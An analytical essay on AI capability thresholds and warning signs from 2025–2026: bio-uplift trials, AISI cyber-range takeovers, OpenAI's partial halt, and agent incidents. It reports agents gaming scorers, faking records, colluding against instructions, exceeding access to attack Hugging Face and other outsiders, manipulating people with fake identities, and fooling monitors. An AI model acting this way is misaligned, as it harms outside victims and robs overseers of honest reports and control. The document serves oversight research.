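In February 2025 both companies warned that their reassurances might soon no longer hold. Anthropic thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Anthropic released that next model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May with ASL-3 protections. Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people without special expertise spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, both with a margin of 13 points either way. Those who used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42%.

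Opus 4 had therefore multiplied the score by about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift was only slightly below 2.8, and the groups were small. If both averages were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, only that it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It left Sonnet 4 under the older protections.

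ASL-3 combines classifiers for exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with more than 100 security controls that make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 provisional and said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

OpenAI followed in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already set out plans in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

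### What a precaution tells the public

Neither company said that chatbots can now help people build biological weapons, though newspaper readers could easily have taken either announcement as an admission of that. How sure a company needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, as with Rudner's drug and belt buckles, so it may take a precaution against something improbable.

Suppose a company applies its protections whenever it estimates at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and its estimates are accurate. If it puts ten models at exactly 10%, it will protect all of them, though about nine won't have needed it. A sceptic who later points to one of these as a false alarm hasn't found a mistake, because the policy is designed to protect some models unnecessarily. For the same reason, activating the protections doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. An outsider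 learns that the company's estimate has reached 10%, which is useful to know if it was 1% the year before.

Even that inference can fail, because a company may become unable to rule out a dangerous capability either because its model has improved or because its tests have become too easy. Anthropic's trial suggests that Opus 4 was more useful than earlier models, but the company would have made the same decision if it had only run out of hard tests.

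A company can also comfortably keep saying "We cannot rule it out," because hardly any affordable trial could contradict it, and a company that has already paid for the protections has little reason to keep investigating. The public would learn more from a precaution if the company also named the trial that would settle the question and said when it expected a result. The obvious candidate was Karnofsky's hardest test, in which novices try harmless work of equal difficulty in a real laboratory.

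### Answering questions and growing cells

By the spring of 2025, AI models were outscoring expert virologists on a written test. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and several other organisations wrote its 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

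Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether such knowledge helps novices. In one, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices who had language models were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the most out of them.

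The other trial took place in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through harmless tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. About half could use the language models available that summer. Active Site registered its analysis plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

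Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the whole core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

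The headline comparison is almost uninformative because there were so few successes. A rough calculation puts the ratio of the two groups' success rates anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8. If AI had doubled the novices' chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about three times out of four. The pooled estimate is better evidence, and it makes a fivefold uplift for a novice look unlikely with those models, though a doubling is still quite possible.

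One trial found a fourfold gain and the other a gain too small to be sure of, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because the trials measured different things. Suppose that a lack of correct answers stops only one beginner in ten, and that other failures come from contaminating samples, misjudging what they see or running out of patience. An adviser who answered every question perfectly could then raise the success rate by at most a ninth. Laboratory work depends partly on manual skill, and a beginner who doesn't realise that something has gone wrong won't know to ask about it.

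A laboratory trial can also understate the danger. The people most likely to attempt an attack may have more training than Active Site's volunteers, and they may gain more from a model's advice because they know what to ask. The models had also improved by the time the results appeared. On the other hand, the volunteers did not have to find a laboratory or supplies. The trial is the best public evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not yet make novices dangerous. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong to act in May, because the trial had not yet started and its results came nine months later.

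### From an undefended network to a hardened one

Cyberattack capabilities can be tested more fully than biological ones, because testers can let a model carry out a whole attack on a network that nobody depends on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for this purpose. A model has to complete many steps in sequence on its own and recover when something fails.

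The Last Ones is a cyber range that AISI describes as a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

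The Last Ones was an easy target. It had about 20 machines, a deliberately planted route through them, and, as AISI acknowledged, no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. The model also started with access to the network. Still, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results support this, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This suggests that Mythos was not special, but it gives no reason to doubt that AI models can carry out such attacks.

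| Simulated network | Published in 2026 | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
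| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts could easily be luck. The stronger sign of progress in May was that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. AISI noted that this improvement came without a new model release, so results from a single test at launch may soon be outdated.

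AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder simulation of the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The simulated network has many of the protections a careful company would use, and nobody deliberately added a vulnerability.

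AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, though it might have with more time or different prompts. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

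AISI was most struck by how the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen models do this in any earlier range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that it has a high success rate against Zero Energy. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. But because all twelve attempts were on the same network, they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed against a different company.

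### What the models did not have to face

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

The models also started closer to their goal than AISI had intended, because a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. They had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI treats the test as one of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. The result therefore mostly measures how well the models can take over a company's network from the inside, rather than how well they can break in. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version. The mistake weakens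 the result, but the result is still relevant because real attackers often get a foothold, for instance with a stolen password.

The most serious limit is that no person or AI was watching for intruders, although Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team a long time to notice. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra hardly improved at evading detection, the ability a watchful defender would test. It succeeded at 52% of those tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates rose more in simulated network attacks, from 94% to 100%, and in finding and exploiting flaws, from 85% to 100%.

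*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits from AISI's technical report. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not run well inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real employees and no cloud services, which most organisations now use. A smaller network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in.

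Other limits of the tests mean that the results may understate what the model can do. AISI thinks that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all have improved the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". The low cost also matters, because an attacker could keep trying new targets. Even if defenders stopped GPT-6.2 Astra 19 times out of 20, such an attacker would take one network for about every $3,400 spent, at the median cost. Against a single target, failed attempts would alert the defenders, so the expected cost of success would be higher.

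AISI's result therefore refutes the claim that no model can take over a hardened network unaided once it has a foothold, which would have been a reasonable claim six months earlier. The result does not show whether a model could do so against a security team.

### What "Critical" required, and what OpenAI did

OpenAI had reached its own conclusion before AISI published. Its framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing.

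That was a precaution, like the biology decisions, but in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

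Irregular judged Astra less capable, concluding that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's and Irregular's conclusions could both be right, because "hardened" has no agreed definition and they tested different targets. AISI's later result supports OpenAI on the second condition if a network without a security team counts as hardened.

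OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI did slow down. On 7 August it paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Staff were supposed to stop the work if the system flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary and they could not show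 within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

This was only a partial halt, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did Astra work that already met the new requirements. The threshold also may not have caused the two-week pause. On 18 August OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Astra findings and the break-in by its agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July, but on 1 September it described the pause as a response to the break-in. If the break-in caused the pause, an accident prompted part of the response that the threshold was supposed to trigger. The update to the framework was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it.

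OpenAI could answer that it complied with the letter of its promise. The framework required a halt only until the company had "specified" adequate safeguards, and it specified new ones on the day it announced that it could not rule out Critical. One weakness of the promise is that OpenAI itself decides whether the threshold has been reached, writes the standard for ending the halt, and judges whether it has met that standard. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

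Astra was still released with considerable safeguards. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and trained the model to refuse more reliably. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success, so OpenAI is right not to rely on refusals alone. It also uses classifiers, watches for patterns across conversations and treats risky accounts more strictly. In addition, it monitors the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

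### How much warning there was

The warnings of February 2025 about biology gave the public about three months' notice before Anthropic stopped ruling out the threshold, and about five before OpenAI did. For High in cybersecurity, the public had about two months' notice. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model might reach that level, and one did in February 2026. For Critical, OpenAI's account suggests that the company itself had hardly any notice. Its statement of 7 August refers to test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion it reached the night before. The release came 27 days later.

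One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, gave an earlier signal. The average number of completed steps had been climbing before any model finished, and the first complete attacks came about five months before GPT-6 Astra's release. Zero Energy gave no such warning. One model always failed and the next always succeeded, and AISI published the result 89 days after the successful model had gone on sale. This is partly because Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic but leaves no fixed list of steps to count, so it is harder to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. AISI could regain some early warning by keeping a few ranges of middling difficulty and by testing models before release, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

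The companies mostly responded as they had promised. Both had their biology protections ready when they released the models, although Anthropic left its contractors' conversations unfiltered for eleven months. OpenAI tightened security and delayed work on Astra at what it called great cost. In each case the company acted on its own tests before any outsider had shown that the danger was real, which is how an if-then commitment should work. The weakest point was the halt, the most demanding promise, which OpenAI kept only in part.

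AI's effect on cyberattacks is also easier to observe than its effect on biological attacks. Biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is very weak evidence about whether AI has made them easier, whereas criminals attack computer networks every day. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

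The NCSC said that the attackers behind that rise were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker could not already do. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Many attackers were using cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or buying illegal access to commercial ones. The rise should therefore not be credited to the abilities that OpenAI calls Critical, and a threshold for novel attacks on hardened targets could not have warned of it. OpenAI's High threshold, which covers models that remove bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale, fits the rise much better, and it was triggered in February.

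Open models also limit how long any company's safeguards can help. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten. If the gap stays the same, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. From then on, OpenAI's filters will not protect anyone from an attacker who downloads the open model and removes its safeguards.

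## Deception and break-outs as warning signs

Capability thresholds concern what an AI system can do, but people have also named warning signs in how systems behave, such as lying to users or breaking out of a test. Such behaviour seems more alarming than ability alone, and it is relevant to the claim that a model could do harm but does not tend to.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that these signs will ever persuade anyone. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), he writes that it was easy in 2010 to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators had neither programmed nor wanted, and edit its own code to gain power or hack its way out of its testing environment. By 2024 AI had done all of these things, and he found every case boring.

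### Two dull break-outs

The Japanese startup Sakana built an "AI scientist" that generates ideas about a computer program, tests them with a coding tool and writes up the results as a paper. The researchers gave it a time limit. When it couldn't finish a good paper in time, it edited its own code to remove the limit. Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had looked into this in depth, was unimpressed. The coding tool works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model removed the limit. The programmers had also made no effort to stop the system from changing its own code.

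OpenAI's o1, nicknamed Strawberry, did some real hacking in a test before its release. OpenAI asked it to break into a protected file and report its contents, but the testers had set up the test environment wrongly, so the file was inaccessible. The model got into a misconfigured part of the computer that it should not have been able to reach, and created a new environment that contained the file. OpenAI called this benign, but added that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same useful things, such as money or computing power. Alexander thought o1 had hardly gone rogue, because people had told a hacking AI to hack, forgotten to put their own computer off limits, and protected that computer badly.

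Lying by AI also caused little alarm. Alexander thinks "hallucinations" is the wrong word for chatbots' inventions, because researchers who isolate the concept of honesty inside a model find that in some sense it "knows" it is lying. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. Nobody had programmed it to do this, and people mostly found it funny.

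He sees the same pattern in tests of intelligence. Chess, conversation and Winograd schemas each seemed to require real understanding until a machine managed them. He offers three explanations and accepts them all: intelligence is easier to mimic than people expected, people are too proud to credit machines with it, and it consists of parts that don't look intelligent once someone understands them. He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and manipulate their users, and people see this as one more problem for cybersecurity staff. He can't say that this reaction would be wrong, because it would have been silly to think GPT-4 was evil for making up journal references.

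### Good explanations and universal excuses

Koppel's explanation of the Sakana case is good because it can be tested. If the tool simply fixes whatever error it sees, it should fix errors just as readily when this gains it nothing, and it should leave the time limit alone if running out of time produces no error message. Anyone with the code could check both predictions. The explanation also shows why the edit was such weak evidence of danger, since a system with no aims of its own would have made the same edit.

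The explanation of the o1 case is right about the motive, but it offers little reassurance. Many people who worry about powerful AI expect it to pursue a goal that people gave it by means they would never have approved, rather than to develop a grudge. In the o1 case, the model used such means on a small scale. It was harmless because it lacked skill, as it could solve some high-school hacking challenges but no college-level ones. That was a good reason not to fear o1, but it no longer applied by the time AI models were taking over hardened networks in tests.

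The weakest explanation is that a behaviour is just a result of how developers train AI. That is true of everything a trained model does, and would be true even if a model poisoned a reservoir. Finding the cause of a behaviour is reassuring only if it tells us when the behaviour will not happen. An engineer who traces a bridge's collapse to metal fatigue has not shown that other bridges are safe. Alexander makes a related point in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, recalling that critics said AI companies would have to get billions of dollars' worth of computing power "magically". The companies then got it by ordinary means.

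Explaining signs away one at a time can also hide how strong the evidence is when they are taken together. Suppose each of five signs is 1.5 times as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Starting from a 10% chance of danger, one sign raises the estimate to only 14%, but five independent signs raise it to 46%. If all five have the same cause, such as training that rewards finishing a task by any means, they may be little stronger as evidence than one. So it matters whether an explanation of the first sign also covers the others.

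The people who named the signs are partly to blame, because "edits its own code" describes both Sakana's error-fixing and the start of a catastrophe. The sign would have been more useful if they had specified that the AI must make the edit after someone has forbidden it, or must try to hide it.

### Commitments written after the event

One proposed remedy is the "retroactive if-then commitment". AI companies would act as if they had made if-then commitments a few years ago, and do now what they would have promised then. In 2020, for instance, they might have promised to pause development if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI has since done these things or come close. Under the proposal, the companies should therefore pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place. Whether a model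 had really deceived anyone would not matter much, because the proposal calls for a pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

One objection is that nobody made this promise. Anyone who writes it now knows which signs have appeared and can choose those, like Mayo's Texan, who shoots first and then paints a bull's-eye around the bullet holes. A real commitment from 2020 might have counted deception only if it harmed someone or served a plan lasting months. Its writers might also have excluded cases like Sakana's if they had known what the first examples would look like.

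This objection is weaker against signs that people wrote down at the time, as Etzioni did with his canaries. A fairer version of the proposal would use every sign in documents published before a certain date, including signs that have not appeared. The original version is still useful for asking people who would have found AI deception alarming in 2020 why they no longer do. They could reasonably answer that they learned the tool fixes every error it sees, but not that they just got used to the deception.

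### The treacherous turn

Good behaviour can be harder to interpret than bad behaviour. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered developers who keep an AI in a closed environment and let it out only if it behaves well there. A friendly AI would behave well, but so would a hostile one that understood its situation, because its developers would shut it down or retrain it if it misbehaved. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

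Good behaviour would then be very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a friendly AI has a 99% chance of behaving well for a month and a patient, hostile one has a 98% chance. If we start with a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, a month of good behaviour lowers it only to 9.9%. A hostile AI's behaviour might even improve as it became more capable, because it would get better at working out what people wanted to see.

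Pessimists could use this idea to dismiss any amount of good behaviour, but it makes some testable claims. It requires the AI to have aims that conflict with its developers' and last long enough to be worth waiting for, to know when people are watching, and to be able to hide its plan. An AI that became capable gradually would probably try to deceive people before it was good at it, so there should be a period of clumsy attempts. If AI became capable without such a period, the idea would lose support. If the attempts became common and then stopped, researchers could not tell from the AI's behaviour alone whether developers had fixed the problem or the AI had learned to hide it.

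### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Clumsy misbehaviour was common in 2026. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The AI agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

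OpenAI and the investigators describe the motive a little differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. OpenAI confirms that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answers. Its scorer did not check how the agents had got them, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

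Because of this difference, hiding the answers better would help against agents that are trying to find them, but not against agents that already have them and are trying to conceal what they did.

The most natural excuse is that the test was broken. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The excuse is therefore useful for predicting when the behaviour is likely. But people will often give agents impossible tasks by accident in ordinary work, and not always with ChatGPT's protections.

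Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A few refused, and one wrote in its reasoning that the others' behaviour was "clearly unethical". OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. OpenAI had noted a small version of this behaviour in o1 two years earlier, so that case was a better warning than it seemed.

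The agents also experimented with deception. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, though all the fakes the investigators found were small trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because people rely on the scorer to learn what the agents did, and faked records can also mislead people who read them directly.

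OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May and their first unintended internet access to 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July either did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Alexander would have predicted much the same, because a stray note from one agent to another looks like a technical oddity.

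The investigators' conclusions about motive are less certain than they would be for a simpler incident. They spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost only at 7 to 13 July, and could not question the model behind about 95% of the activity. Their agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so, to read most of them. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, when one agent sent malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive.

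### Anthropic withdraws an explanation

Anthropic's four break-ins involved fewer agents, each working alone, but the company learned more about why they happened. When it disclosed the first three on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed it.

If that was the reason, clearer evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the models from midway through the transcripts with the evidence changed. Claude Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model also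 admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

The explanation did not fit Claude Opus 4.7 at all. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead. An internal research model at first decided that it had reached a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised that the internet was real. It carried on in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

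By September Anthropic had withdrawn its first explanation and instead blamed "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It also admitted that Claude's statements had not justified such strong claims about what Claude believed. Duhem would have required physiologists to run the experiment before offering such an explanation, but Anthropic did at least run it afterwards and publish the result.

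One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in even if it had been running, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI also accepted an innocent explanation from a model it was supposed to check. Such explanations may therefore become harder to resist as companies leave more of the checking to AI.

Anthropic then simulated the circumstances. In one version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models may be safer, but Anthropic says it is hard to know how concerning the 30% is. In a replication of the Mythos 5 break-in, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. The test exaggerates the danger if the models feel free to do harm because a situation isn't real, but understates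 it if they sometimes behave well because they suspect a test.

On 4 August, AISI reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain the incident. Agents using OpenAI's models were also involved, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how the agents created fake human identities to manipulate people. Agents seldom tried to deceive people in the Hugging Face transcripts, but they did in this incident.

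Moody thinks the word "rogue" unhelpfully makes software sound human, but still finds parts of the incidents worrying. That seems right, because people can object to agents breaking into a company's servers without assuming the agents wanted freedom.

### Which claims the incidents refute

| Claim about AI agents | After the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|
| They cannot get out of a closed test environment | False, because OpenAI's agents did |
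| They do not attack outsiders whom nobody chose as targets | False for agents from both companies |
| If they do, it is because they think the target is simulated | False for Opus 4.7 and many of OpenAI's agents, and doubtful for Mythos 5 |
| They do not work together against their instructions | False for OpenAI's agents |
| They never try to deceive people | False, though rare in the Hugging Face transcripts |
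| They do not seek lasting power for themselves | Not refuted, since the known aims were to complete or cheat on tests |
| They are not about to cause a catastrophe | Not refuted, but harder to defend by pointing to their good behaviour |

The incidents suggest recklessness more than treachery. A patient, hostile AI would be unlikely to draw attention to itself for a test score, so the attack on Hugging Face makes it somewhat less likely that those agents were waiting for a better opportunity. We can infer little from it about agents that nobody has caught. OpenAI concluded that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", a stronger admission than it made about o1.

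Alexander had suggested that nothing would seem scary once a real AI had done it. This still looked plausible in late July, when Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. A month later, after the METR and Redwood investigation came out, Platformer described alarmed messages all over social media. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and Alexander's post, *The Hugging Face Incident*, compared it to the work of a nation state. Unlike Sakana's edit, the attack had a real victim, and outsiders had read the agents' reasoning and published some of it. Alexander's prediction was too strong, but he was right that each new sign would come with an ordinary explanation and that people would be slow to react to the small early cases.

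### Means, motive and opportunity

METR had studied a very similar danger shortly before. In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI between 16 February and 16 March.

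METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents are able to take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three, so showing that any one was missing would rule it out. Correspondingly, "not dangerous" could mean that agents are unable to do harm, that they are not inclined to try, or that safeguards would stop them.

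METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

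Part of the evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed because they had to write down their reasoning for hard tasks, though later models need to do so less.

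METR judged overall that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In particular, they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

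The Hugging Face attack fits the first part of this judgement fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, but it had neither known about nor permitted their joint project. It is less clear whether the attack also showed greater robustness. OpenAI's security team unknowingly wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt a system in early July, and agents had a new one by 8 July. But the team did not know what the agents were doing, so it was not trying to shut them down. Once OpenAI began investigating unusual activity on 19 July, it traced the attack to its agents within a day. This is consistent with METR's claim about active investigations, but for weeks there was no such investigation. METR also gave no measure of robustness, so nobody can say how much it has increased.

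METR's claim was still easier to check than most. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writes that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk "that can be cleanly verified or falsified". She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training has taught a model to game the tests.

### Who could withdraw, and what they could remove

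The four companies could not veto METR's report, whereas OpenAI could have vetoed METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But a company could leave the project without anyone announcing it, until it had approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR found.

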